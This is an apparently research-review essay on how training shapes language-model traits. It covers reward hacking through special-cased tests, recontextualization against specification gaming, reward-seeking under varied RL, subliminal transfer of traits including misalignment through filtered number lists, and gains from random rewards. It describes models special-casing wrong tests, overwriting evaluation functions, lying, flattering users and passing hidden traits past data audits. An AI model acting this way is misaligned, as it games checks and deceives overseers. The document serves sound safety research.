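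Each task asked for a short Python function and listed some test cases, one of which was wrong. To pass them all, the model had to write a special case for the wrong test, which the researchers counted as a hack. They generated solutions under a system prompt that told the model to pass the tests even if this required special-casing, and warned that it would get no reward otherwise. Of the resulting solutions, 28 per cent were hacks. The researchers sampled ten solutions per problem, used a language model to select honest ones, and removed any hacks that remained. They also searched the data by hand and found two or three hacks that the language model had missed. The final dataset had 146 solutions and no hacks.

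They fine-tuned the model on these solutions with the system prompt deleted, and fine-tuned a control model with the prompt left in. On new problems of the same kind, the control model hacked less than the original, as expected after training only on honest solutions. The model trained without the prompt hacked significantly more than the original. The labels were the same in both runs, so they can't explain the difference.

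The data still contained the reasoning that came before each solution. In one case, the task was to return the smallest of three numbers, and the model wrote that a test's expected output was wrong. It discussed adding a condition to work around this, then wrote the correct function. Fine-tuning made the whole passage more probable, including the discussion of a workaround.

Price's equation needs one more term to cover this. If c stands for the prompt during generation and 0 for the prompt during training, the trait's average in the accepted data differs from what the model would ordinarily write by

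(E_c[z] − E₀[z]) + Cov_c(a, z)/ā_c.

The first part is the effect of the prompt and the second is the effect of the filter. Suppose the model plans to satisfy the tests in 10 per cent of its ordinary solutions and in 40 per cent under the hack-encouraging prompt, and that removing the hacks lowers the figure to 32 per cent. The filter has removed the hacks, but the rate in the remaining data is still 22 points above the model's ordinary rate, so training on them pushes the habit up.

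When the researchers published the result, one reader objected that the example traces looked very suspicious, and that if all the traces were like that, it would hardly be surprising that the model learned to hack. The researchers drew ten traces at random and judged two as suspicious as their examples, one borderline and seven innocent. They then had a language model classify the reasoning in the full dataset. Half of the traces contained a mention of the test cases, 32 per cent a stated intention to pass them, and 20 per cent an observation that a test was wrong.

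These figures only partly answer the objection. Most of the traces do not discuss hacking, but a third state an intention to pass the tests, enough that a person reading through the data would have noticed. The experiment is good evidence that a filter on outcomes can miss something important in the reasoning, but much weaker evidence that the missed material is hard to see.

Models can also pick up traits from text that seems unrelated to those traits, mainly when the model that generated the text and the model trained on it are closely related. To test whether this explained the result, the researchers trained other OpenAI models on the same solutions. Training without the system prompt increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often. In every model, training without the prompt led to more hacking than training with it, so the effect does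 not depend entirely on the models being closely related. The different directions make sense if the honest endings reduce hacking while the reasoning increases it. For a model that already hacks most of the time, the honest endings differ more from its usual behavior than the reasoning does.

Training on the code alone, with the reasoning removed, would test this explanation directly, and the researchers agreed that the comparison would be valuable. They also found the effect in a multiple-choice version of the task, but they think it is almost certainly not why frontier models hack today.

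They also reported that training on honest solutions without the prompt produced nearly as much hacking as training on hacks with the prompt left in. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect, because a model trained on hacks alongside an instruction to hack may learn to hack only when told to. Training on hacks without the prompt produced the most hacking.

### Recontextualization

Recontextualization generates responses under a prompt that discourages some misbehaviour, then trains the model on them as though they had been responses to a prompt that permits it. The reasoning is that if deleting an instruction to misbehave can teach misbehaviour, adding one might teach the opposite.

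Training on the same responses can raise or lower a model's rate of lying, depending on the prompt they are paired with. Suppose a model lies in 10 per cent of its responses when the prompt asks for honesty, and a faulty filter accepts 80 per cent of lies but only 40 per cent of honest responses. Lies then make up about 18 per cent of the accepted data. Ordinary training, which keeps the honesty prompt, pushes the rate of lying under that prompt up from 10 per cent towards 18. But if the model would lie 60 per cent of the time under a prompt that invites lying, training on the same data under that prompt pushes the rate down from 60 per cent towards 18, even though the filter still accepts lies more often than honest responses. The effect under a neutral prompt depends on how well the change carries over.

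*Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* reports that the method worked against four kinds of misbehaviour: overfitting to evaluation criteria at the expense of quality, special-casing code to pass incorrect tests, overwriting the evaluation function instead of writing correct code, and flattering the user.

In one experiment, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini write 50 responses to each request, and a judge picked the best by a crude criterion, such as whether it contained certain keywords. Ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen responses taught the model to exploit the criterion. With recontextualization, the model exploited such criteria less than it had before any training. A general instruction to overfit worked better as the training prompt than a description of the specific exploit, so developers may not have to predict exactly how a model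 will cheat. To test flattery, the researchers put Qwen3-8B-Base through three rounds of sampling and fine-tuning with a reward for both quality and flattery. The model trained with recontextualization matched the ordinarily trained one in quality and flattered less.

An experiment on lying was harder to interpret. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO and a reward that penalised lies only if a detector caught them, which it did 70 per cent of the time. Recontextualization reduced lying and increased the true reward, but the team later found another possible cause. GRPO excludes many responses from the update if their probability has shifted too far since the model generated them, and changing the prompt shifts the probabilities on its own. A large share of the responses had therefore been excluded, which made training gentler. Random prompts gave comparable results, and so did ordinary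 training with the same shift added artificially. The benefit of recontextualization in this experiment therefore did not depend on what the new prompt meant. The team now recommends a different calculation that avoids the problem.

The method also has drawbacks. When the researchers used a detector that caught 95 per cent of lies, ordinary training reduced lying by itself and did slightly better than recontextualization. In the flattery experiment, the recontextualized model scored about 2 per cent lower on IFEval, a test of precise instruction-following, which is a natural side effect of the method. In the lying experiment, for example, only a quarter of the model's responses were deceptive at the start, but some runs attached an instruction to lie to all of them. A model trained on honest responses to requests for lies could learn to be honest or to pay less attention to requests. The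 researchers also suspect that the benefit may fade over long training runs if the model comes to behave the same way under both prompts, although they have not seen this happen.

### Which traits spread furthest

Price's equation can show how much a trait changed between two checkpoints, but Soubki and colleagues acknowledge that it can't forecast the rest of a run. The covariance changes as the model changes. Forecasting requires explaining why certain traits keep receiving more reward than others.

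*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for describing the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. Researchers have mostly debated these pressures in words, and the aim is to measure them so that developers can intervene on the cause of a bad trait. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computation, favours strategies that work in many environments. The most worrying example is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader rewards and does that on any task.

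A simple calculation shows why variety could have this effect. Suppose that a strategy's odds grow tenfold for every 100 updates in which it is rewarded, and that a trick specific to one environment starts out 10,000 times as likely as reward-seeking. If 1,000 updates all take place in that environment, the odds of both strategies grow by the same factor, so the trick stays 10,000 times as likely. If the updates are spread evenly over ten environments, the trick is rewarded in only 100 updates and its odds grow tenfold, while reward-seeking is rewarded in all 1,000 and its odds grow by a factor of ten billion. This result depends mostly on the strong assumption that reward-seeking learned in one environment carries over completely to the others.

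*Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, reaches a similar conclusion. The less likely a model is to reason about reward at the start, the more varied its training must be before such reasoning takes over, and the boundary is roughly a straight line on log-log axes. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* also finds that the starting point matters, and describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics. Likewise, in the verbal-tic example, Method A gains 19 points in its first round when the model starts out using the tic 30 per cent of the time, but only 1.2 points when it starts at 1 per cent.

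The evidence on whether real training produces reward-seekers is mixed. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement-learning run and taught each one that its grader rewarded one behavior while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader rewarded. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the blogger vigji (2026) tried to replicate this with Olmo 3 by comparing checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect.

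If o3's training was more varied than Olmo's, the two results are what van der Weij and colleagues would predict. But the models also differ in size and in how long they trained, and either difference could explain the results. A cleaner test would start several runs from one checkpoint, give each the same amount of computation, and vary only the number of environments.

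## Traits carried by outputs whose content looks unrelated

The honest solutions that made GPT-4o-mini hack more often still contained talk of hacking that a careful reader could have found. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) trained one model on lists of numbers written by another model that preferred owls. The trained model came to prefer owls too, although the researchers could find no trace of owls in the numbers. Nature published the work in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. Other researchers have since debated how the effect works and whether it occurs only under one fine-tuning method that uses little compute.

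### Owls, numbers and misalignment

In the experiment, the researchers give a copy of a base model a trait, either through fine-tuning or with a system prompt such as "You love owls". This copy, the generator, continues lists of random numbers, and a filter discards every response that contains anything other than numbers in the required format. The researchers then fine-tune a fresh copy of the base model on the remaining lists, without the system prompt, and ask this learner about its favourite animal in many different ways.

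Learners based on GPT-4.1 named the generator's favourite animal or tree over 60 per cent of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). When the generator had no favourite, the figure was 12 per cent. The 12 per cent figure is the right baseline, because training on lists of numbers can change a model's answers about animals even when the generator has no favourite. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports such shifts after training on trait-free data, and their size depended strongly on how probable the animal was before training.

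Misalignment, here a tendency to give harmful answers, spread in the same way. Cloud and colleagues removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from a misaligned generator's lists, and the learner still became misaligned. In another version, the generator wrote out its reasoning on math problems. A filter kept only correct solutions, as in ordinary rejection sampling, and also required the reasoning to look aligned. The learner still became misaligned, while learners trained on the reasoning of aligned generators did not.

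The researchers also looked for a hidden meaning in the data by reading many examples, asking language models to classify them, and placing examples in a model's prompt instead of training on them. None of these methods reliably revealed the trait. The trait also failed to pass reliably between different base models. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano generator affected a GPT-4.1 nano learner but not one based on Qwen2.5. If the lists had contained a message that any capable reader could decode, Qwen2.5 should have picked it up too. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did affect each other, probably because both descend from the same checkpoint.

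### Why imitation pulls the learner towards the generator

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that makes the effect less mysterious. Suppose the generator and the learner start from the same weights, and acquiring the trait has moved the generator's weights by a small step d. Let J be the matrix that describes how much each of the model's outputs on some prompt changes when each weight changes. The generator's outputs on that prompt then differ from the learner's by approximately Jd. If the learner takes one gradient step of size η to reduce half the squared difference, its weights move by

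Δ = η Jᵀ(Jd),

and the product of the two movements is

d · Δ = η dᵀJᵀJd = η ‖Jd‖² ≥ 0.

A squared length is never negative, so the learner's step never points away from the generator's, whatever the prompt is about. The product is zero only if d doesn't change the outputs on that prompt, in which case there is nothing to imitate. With the loss that language models normally use, the variance of the changes in the token scores replaces the squared length, and it can't be negative either.

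A model with two weights, a and b, shows how a preference can be passed on through numbers. Let its number output be a + b and its owl score be a − 2b. Fine-tuning the generator to prefer owls moves its weights in the direction that raises the owl score fastest, say by d = (0.1, −0.2). This raises its owl score by 0.5 and lowers its number output by 0.1. The learner is trained only on the number output. With a learning rate of η = 0.5, it matches the generator's output by changing its weights by (−0.05, −0.05), which also raises its own owl score by 0.05.

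The proof requires the learner and generator to start from the same weights. A learner that starts from other weights has a different J, and its outputs differ from the generator's for many reasons unrelated to owls. The two matrices then no longer combine into a square, so the product can be positive or negative.

Even with a shared start, a learner can move towards the generator's weights without acquiring its trait. Suppose the generator in the example had instead moved by (0.1, 0), raising its owl score by 0.1. The learner would move by (0.05, 0.05), which still has a positive product with d, but its owl score would fall by 0.05. The guarantee extends to the trait if the generator acquired it through a single small gradient step, because d then points in the direction that most improves the trait.

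Real fine-tuning takes many steps, and *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) argues that the theorem is best read as a claim about models near the shared starting point. A generator that has moved further from that point gives a clearer signal at first, but many-step training may recover a smaller fraction of its movement. The theorem also sets no minimum size for the effect. In the single-step analysis of *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), the effect weakens when the learner imitates far fewer outputs than the network has internal dimensions.

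The theorem does not cover the best-known experiment, in which a system prompt makes the generator prefer owls. The generator has the same weights as the learner, so d is zero. The filter also changes which outputs the learner imitates. The theorem therefore does not explain why a prompt leaves the same kind of trace in the outputs as a change in the weights.

### What in the numbers does the work

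Zur, Loftus and colleagues, in *It's Owl in the Numbers*, proposed *token entanglement*. A language model has far more tokens than dimensions in its final layer, so it cannot adjust the probability of each token independently. Raising the probability of "owl" also raises that of some unrelated tokens, such as "087". A generator that favors owls would therefore write "087" more often, and training on "087" would make "owl" more probable.

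*Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes a causal test that used noise instead of number lists. After training a learner, the experimenters replaced the part of its output layer that produces the trait word with substitutes that overlapped to varying degrees with other words. The trait did not leak when the substitute had no overlap, and more overlap generally gave a larger boost. With number lists, entanglement also had a causal effect, but not the dominant one.

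Simon Schrodi and colleagues pointed to *divergence tokens*, the positions in a list where generators with different favourites would write different numbers. They found that transfer survives when the training data exclude entangled tokens, but disappears when training ignores the divergence tokens. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) supports this finding, using a method that estimates how much each training token influenced the learner. For most animals, the method mainly picked out divergence tokens, and training on the most influential of the other tokens did not reproduce the effect. The pattern was weaker in OLMo models. This evidence shows where the signal is but does not explain it, since under any explanation a learner could hardly discover the generator's favourite from positions where the favourite makes no difference.

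In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied the models' activations, their internal state as they process text. A steering vector is a fixed set of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to push it towards some behaviour. The team calculated one vector from how "You love cats" changed the generator's activations, and another from how fine-tuning changed the learner's. The two vectors became steadily more similar during training. For a learner trained on neutral numbers, the similarity stayed at about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction.

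Removing the vector from the generator while it wrote its lists, with the system prompt still in place, prevented nearly all of the transfer. Adding the vector to a generator without such a prompt produced transfer. Undoing the learner's shift along its own vector removed more than half of the trait. Across 16 animals, the preference transferred more strongly when the vector had a stronger effect on the untrained model (a correlation of 0.75), and it did not transfer for the four animals where the vector had no effect.

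This account has the strongest causal evidence of the three, and it helps explain the prompted generator, because adding a vector to the activations acts much like a small change in the weights. It is still incomplete. Blank and colleagues acknowledge that the vector doesn't reproduce the whole effect in Qwen, and that longer training gave less clear results. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) also found that steering success predicted transfer in Pythia-160M, a small model, but the relationship disappeared once they controlled for how strongly the generator preferred the animal.

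### The dispute over low-rank fine-tuning

Much of the work on open models uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each weight matrix W₀ and trains only a small addition to it:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA.

B and A are thin matrices, and α scales their product. The rank r limits the number of independent directions in which the weights can change, whereas full fine-tuning has no such limit.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trained learners on 10,000 lists at many LoRA ranks. As rank increased, transfer rose and then fell, peaking at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles. Full fine-tuning produced no transfer. Transfer also depended on the system prompt. A learner trained at rank 32 under Qwen's default system prompt mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers under that prompt, but in 12.9 per cent when the system prompt was empty. Blank and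 colleagues also saw no transfer under full fine-tuning, and found that transfer required an adaptive optimizer, one that scales the step for each weight separately.

In a November reply, *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) pointed out that Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate for every rank, although low ranks need larger steps. With the rate tuned for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as rank increased. After training on 25,800 lists from a generator with a preference for cats, a rank-1 learner named cats 87 per cent of the time and a fully fine-tuned one 3 per cent. But with 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning also gave strong transfer. A non-adaptive optimizer also produced transfer with 100,000 distinct lists, but not with 10,000 lists repeated for the same number of steps.

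Feng and colleagues suggest that a flexible learner with few lists can memorise them one by one, while a more constrained learner, or one with too many lists to memorise, does better by learning what the lists have in common. In their account, the generator's preference is a simple way to capture that. They tuned the learning rate to maximise transfer, which is a fair way to test whether the effect can occur but gives little evidence of how often it would occur with ordinary settings.

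Other results also count against the artifact claim and suggest that LoRA often makes the effect easier to produce but is not necessary. Tang and colleagues found transfer in Pythia-160M under full fine-tuning with a non-adaptive optimizer. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), the trait's log-probability rose by 3.42 at rank 256, almost as much as at rank 8 (3.87). In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026), AI agents discovered that high-rank LoRA transfers a preference for cats better when it changes only the early layers, and the same was true of all five traits tested in follow-up runs.

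### What would decide between the explanations

Some of these explanations are compatible. For example, the learner might acquire a steering vector mainly from the divergence tokens, and entanglement might be one reason the generator's choices differ at those positions. An experiment can still measure how much each contributes.

If entanglement between individual tokens fully explained the transfer, the order of the numbers shouldn't matter. Tang and colleagues tested this by recording how often a biased generator used each number, then building lists with the same frequencies but no other dependence between the numbers. These lists kept 40 to 92 per cent of the transfer in Pythia models but only 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo models. Cloud and colleagues had found that shuffling numbers across responses sharply reduced transfer in GPT-4.1 nano. How much frequency and order each contribute evidently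 differs from model to model, so a fair comparison of the explanations would have to test them all on the same model.

The most useful test of the steering-vector account would be to repeat the removal experiment on a fully fine-tuned learner that acquired its preference from 500,000 lists. If removing the vector left the preference intact, the account would hold only for low-rank training. Feng and colleagues found that the weights of such fully fine-tuned learners change in many directions at once. This is only a weak reason to doubt the account, because a complicated change in the weights can still shift the activations in a single direction.

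### How much the shared base matters

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) treats the generator as essentially a random network that scrambles a preference into number patterns. On this view, only a learner with the same internal structure could recover the preference, so the two models would strictly need a shared starting point. Tang and colleagues tested this requirement on families of small models that differ in initial weights, pretraining data order, or both. They compared each learner's preference for the generator's preferred animal with that of control learners trained on neutral numbers.

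| Generator and learner | Learners that beat every control | Median gain among those learners (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

A shared base is therefore not necessary, but it makes a very large difference. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models tended to come after long training that damaged the learner's general language ability, so these results may overstate transfer in practice.

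Transfer between unrelated models can also be a sign that the content contains evidence of the trait. In a variant called phantom transfer, a generator with a particular preference answers ordinary instructions, and a filter removes every answer that seems to refer to that preference. A learner from another model family can still acquire the preference by training on the remaining answers. According to Feng and colleagues, later investigation found subtle traces of the preference in the text, and people and language models can often identify them.

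### When the learner acquires a different trait

Experiments usually plant one trait, such as a fondness for owls, and then test for that same trait. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, planted each of 30 traits in a category, such as colours, and measured the change in all 30. They repeated this under 30 conditions with different models, categories and types of data. In 678 of the 900 cases, another trait gained more than the planted one, and in 508 of those, a related trait gained more than the planted one.

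The planted trait still came first in 222 cases, compared with about 30 expected if it had no advantage over the other 29, so the transfer is far from random. But the learner can pick up a related preference much more strongly than the planted one. When the generator preferred vermilion, the learner's log-probability for "red" rose by 10.89 compared with a control learner, a roughly 50,000-fold increase in probability. "Scarlet" rose by 6.21 and "vermilion" by only 0.16. Even an auditor who knew the generator's exact preference would have found almost nothing by testing the learner for that preference alone.

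Some of the changes had little to do with the generator's preference. Before training, the model's usual favourite colour was blue, at 88.5 per cent. Early in training, blue became less probable for 29 of the 30 generators, which left more probability for almost every other colour. A rise in "emerald" could therefore come from the generator's preference for emerald or from the general drop in blue, and only comparison with a control learner can distinguish the two.

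The pattern across traits is also evidence in the dispute over mechanism. Zhao and Zhong compared it with several measurements of the untrained model. Measures based on entanglement predicted it poorly, with correlations between −0.13 and 0.44. Steering the model with the vector from the generator's prompt predicted it better, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.81. These are only correlations, but they favour the account of Blank and colleagues.

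### Ten generations of owls

A model trained on another model's outputs can in turn generate training data for the next model. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 90 answers that all named the owl, then had it write 30,000 lists of numbers. They trained a fresh copy of the base model on the lists that passed a format filter, had that copy write lists for the next, and continued for ten generations. Across three chains, the first generator mentioned owls in every answer to questions about choosing an animal. The rate fell to 55.6 per cent after one generation of training on numbers and to 21.1 per cent after ten. The base model never mentioned owls in 300 answers.

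With an empty system prompt, the tenth-generation learners mentioned owls in none of 180 answers, much as Nief and colleagues' results would suggest. But their activations were shifted in the original generator's direction on every test question. When the researchers added the learners' own shift to the untouched base model, it mentioned owls in 18.9 per cent of answers under the same empty prompt. The learners had kept something that could produce the trait, even though their answers under that prompt didn't show it.

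These rates are not typical, because the researchers chose two of the three chains for having a first generator whose lists mostly passed the filter. Eight generators, trained identically except for the random seed, all mentioned owls in every answer, but the share of their lists that passed ranged from 1.5 to 96.5 per cent. In a fourth chain, where few lists passed, the trait died out. Ten generations are too few to tell whether the trait would eventually vanish or level off.

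Roe and colleagues followed seven traits through repeated fine-tuning on ordinary text. The traits mostly held steady or decayed, and in the rare runs where one grew stronger, the model's writing got worse. Each round restarted from the base model, as in the owl chains. If a developer keeps training the same weights instead, small shifts could add up. Vo and colleagues propose rerunning their chains with preference training and without the restart, and they cite Roe and colleagues for the possibility that a trait would then grow instead of decaying.

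### Why reading the data is not enough

Subliminal learning is most likely when the generator and the learner share a base model, as they always do in self-training. But training a model on its own unselected samples leaves it unchanged on average, so not every round introduces hidden traits. The risk comes from anything that makes the generator differ from the learner, such as an instruction that developers delete before training or extra training that only the generator received.

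Developers commonly introduce such differences deliberately. For example, NVIDIA's specialists for Nemotron 3.5 Super came from the same checkpoint that later learned from them, and the theorem assumes this shared starting point. If reinforcement learning had also made the mathematics specialist overconfident, some of that overconfidence could pass to the learner through correct, unremarkable solutions.

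In on-policy distillation, the teacher writes none of the text, so the text may contain nothing suspicious. Tang and colleagues found that a teacher's preference for an animal passed easily to the student this way, even though they had screened the text for the animal's name and related words. The teacher still gave that name a slightly higher probability at positions where the text mentioned no animal. Removing animal names from the calculation greatly reduced the transfer, but did not eliminate it when the teacher and student shared a base model.

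Rewriting the data is not a reliable remedy either. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* reports that learners still acquired the trait from paraphrased data in many configurations. A reader can remove explicit references to a trait but cannot tell from the text alone whether the rest is harmless. Feng and colleagues trained two learners on the same lists, varying only the training method, and one named cats 3 per cent of the time while the other named them 87 per cent of the time.

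## Reinforcement learning gains that appear under random rewards

A training signal with no information about which answers are right can make a model better at mathematics. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialized for mathematics, with GRPO and gave each response a reward of 1 or 0 by coin toss. This raised the model's accuracy on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 competition problems, by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4 per cent. Rewarding correct answers instead raised it by 29.1 points.

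The researchers also tried several rewards between these extremes.

| Responses that earn the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| Those that match the answer key | 29.1 |
| Those that match the original model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Those that match a wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A random half | 21.4 |
| Those that put any answer in a box, as the prompt asks | 13.8 |

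Only the random reward does not depend on the model's response. To earn the reward for a wrong answer, the model must still reach a definite result. Shao and colleagues took the wrong labels from the model's own mistaken majority answers, and they suggest that many of these labels were close to the right ones.

The same random rewards had little effect on Llama and OLMo models or made them worse, and the OLMo models improved substantially only with rewards for correct answers. Even for Qwen, the substitute rewards helped much less on the 2025 AIME competition, whose problems postdate the models' training data. They changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and rewarding correct answers worked clearly better.

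Subtracting the 21.4-point gain under random rewards from the 29.1-point gain under correct answers would give the answer key's contribution, 7.7 points, only if the model trained on correct answers had also made the full random-reward improvement. But the two runs changed the model's behaviour in different ways.

### Reasoning in code

Before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python in 65 per cent of its MATH-500 solutions. It could not run the code, so it also wrote the output it expected. These solutions were right 60.9 per cent of the time, while solutions in ordinary language were right 28.0 per cent of the time. Random rewards eventually raised the share of solutions with code to 95.6 per cent. Rewarding correct answers also raised the share at first, but it later fell as the model got better at reasoning in ordinary language.

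The calculation is the same as for the verbal tic in rejection sampling. If the accuracy of each method had stayed fixed, the shift towards code alone would have raised the model's overall accuracy to 59.5 per cent (0.956 × 60.9 + 0.044 × 28.0), which accounts for about 10 of the 21.4 points gained. An experiment by Shao and colleagues suggests a somewhat larger share. When they made the untrained model open every solution with "Let's solve this using Python", its accuracy rose by 15 points. The same opening cut the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8 to 15.2 per cent.

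Code explains only part of the gains. When the researchers withheld the reward from every response containing "python", the reward for boxed answers stopped helping, but the reward for wrong answers helped as much as before on MATH-500. Other habits, such as repeating text less often, can also matter. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B was worse at reasoning in code than in words, and almost all of its improvement came from problems where it stopped using code.

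This accounts for much of what changed in Qwen2.5-Math, but not for why coin tosses would favour code.

### What a zero average leaves open

GRPO compares each response with its group, so when rewards are random and most of the rewarded solutions are correct, most of the penalised ones are too. The gains therefore can't be explained by most of the rewarded solutions being correct. Suppose four responses receive rewards of 1, 0, 1, 0, which give advantages of +1, −1, +1, −1. The rewards 0, 1, 0, 1 were equally likely and would have produced exactly the opposite update. Averaged over the coin tosses, the update is zero, as the score identity implies. This is true even if another model wrote the responses, since the tosses don't depend on the text.

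The two remaining possibilities are that some other part of the algorithm pushes the model in a consistent direction or that the random updates improve it by chance.

A zero average update does not imply zero average change in behaviour. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, give the approximate expected change in a smooth quantity f after one random step of size η:

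E[change in f] ≈ (η²/2) tr(HC),

where H describes how f curves as the weights change, C is the covariance of the random update, and tr adds up the diagonal entries of their product. For example, suppose a model uses a good method 10 per cent of the time, and a random step moves the log-odds of using it up or down by 1. The new probability is either 23.2 or 3.9 per cent, which averages 13.6. A method that starts at 90 per cent would fall to 86.4 on average. Chance alone can therefore make a rare method more common across many runs, but it can also make a common one rarer, and Qwen's use of code was already common.

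### Clipping

Shao and colleagues instead point to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far the model moves from the version that generated the rollouts. In their setup, the algorithm made eight updates on each batch of rollouts. A token dropped out of later updates on that batch if it had a positive advantage and its probability had already risen by more than 20 per cent, or if it had a negative advantage and its probability had fallen by more than 20 per cent.

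These limits affect likely and unlikely tokens differently. A token with probability 0.02 has an upper limit of 0.024. A token with probability 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which it can't reach, so clipping never stops its probability from rising, though it can stop it from falling. As a result, random rewards tend to make the model's likely choices more likely. In Qwen2.5-Math, one such choice is to write code, which happens to help. The abstract of the paper's 2026 revision gives this as the main explanation.

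The experiments without clipping are less decisive than they appear. Shao and colleagues disabled clipping in three ways, and none gave a dependable improvement. But two of them changed the batch sizes so that each batch had only one update, which cut the total number of updates to an eighth. The third removed clipping from the code and gave erratic results, with some runs still reaching high accuracy.

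Mao and colleagues trained OLMo-2 7B models with one update per batch. In an early set of 55 runs, no token moved outside the clipping limits, yet one run with random rewards rose from 16.0 to 85.5 per cent on arithmetic word problems, so a large gain does not require clipping. Clipping may still explain why Qwen2.5-Math improved so dependably, since chance alone is a poor explanation for that.

Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, agree that clipping under random rewards makes a model's outputs more predictable, but they find that this is not enough on its own to improve performance.

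### Memorised answers

The model may also have seen the test problems before. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in automatic rewards, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6 per cent of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60 per cent of each, compared with 3.8 per cent for a Llama model. Mingqi Wu and colleagues tested the idea with newly generated arithmetic problems, whose answers the model could not have memorised. Correct rewards led to sustained improvement on these problems, but random and incorrect rewards did not.

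*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training with uninformative rewards switches the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. Its evidence, which includes interventions on individual neurons, suggests that the middle layers retrieve an answer and later layers adapt to it. The paper also reports smaller gains on LiveMathBench, a newer benchmark, and tentatively attributes them to better formatting or unused ability.

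Memorised answers probably explain part of the MATH-500 result, but two findings suggest that they don't explain all of it. Shao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B remained accurate when the numbers in familiar problems changed, which it could not have done by recalling stored answers. When the story in the problems changed but the mathematics stayed the same, the model stopped writing code. This behaviour looks more like a memorised way of handling a certain kind of question than a memorised answer.

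OLMo models also sometimes improved greatly on word problems that Mao and colleagues had generated themselves. This makes it unlikely that the models were recalling particular answers, but they may have been familiar with the type of problem, because the training and test problems could share templates and OLMo's earlier training included similar school mathematics. The finding is compatible with Wu and colleagues' negative result, because only some of the OLMo runs improved and the two teams used different models and problems.

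### Stronger models and weak baselines

Chen and colleagues argue that random rewards do less damage to a model that already solves most problems, because it produces few wrong solutions for a coin flip to reward. This could explain why strong models hold up better than weak ones under such training. It is less clear why strong models would improve, since half of their correct solutions also go unrewarded, and the expected update before clipping is zero for strong and weak models alike.

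The size of Qwen's improvement also depends on the starting score. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post by the same team, reports that an irrelevant prompt improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 per cent over the default prompt, without any training. Shao and colleagues describe one such prompt as typesetters' placeholder text. If the 19.4 figure is in percentage points, like the team's other results, the irrelevant prompt raised the score nearly as much as training with random rewards did.

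The team presumably chose this default prompt for its high score, and it found that its training results held up under several prompts, so the choice was not simply a mistake. But a 21-point gain over the score with one prompt is weak evidence of greater mathematical ability when switching to another prompt raises the score almost as much. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that the method for extracting a model's final answer can also shift scores on MATH, the dataset behind MATH-500, by up to 10 points.

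### Two learners, the same coin tosses

In an ordinary run, a stronger model also writes better rollouts, so its success could come from the rollouts or from how it responds to training on them. Mao and colleagues separated the two with a crossed experiment. They took one OLMo-2 checkpoint from the end of pretraining and another from 5 billion tokens into mid-training, a stage that uses more carefully chosen data. They had each checkpoint write a set of rollouts, assigned random rewards, and trained both checkpoints on both sets, with 16 runs of 500 updates for each combination. The two learners in each pair of runs saw the same text and rewards.

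| Rollouts written by | Learner | Accuracy before | Best final accuracy | Mean gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 9.5% | 0.6 |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 80.0% | 4.5 |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 14.0% | 2.9 |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 57.0% | 13.7 |

The later checkpoint gained more than the earlier one from either set of rollouts, so rollout quality cannot be the whole explanation. Quality does seem to matter, since both checkpoints did better with the later checkpoint's rollouts, as Chen and colleagues would expect.

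The evidence is stronger with the later checkpoint's rollouts, where no single run could account for the difference. With the earlier checkpoint's rollouts, the later learner gained an average of 4.5 points over 16 runs, but 4.2 of those points came from one run that gained 66.5. The other 15 runs gained about 0.4 points on average, no more than the earlier learner did.

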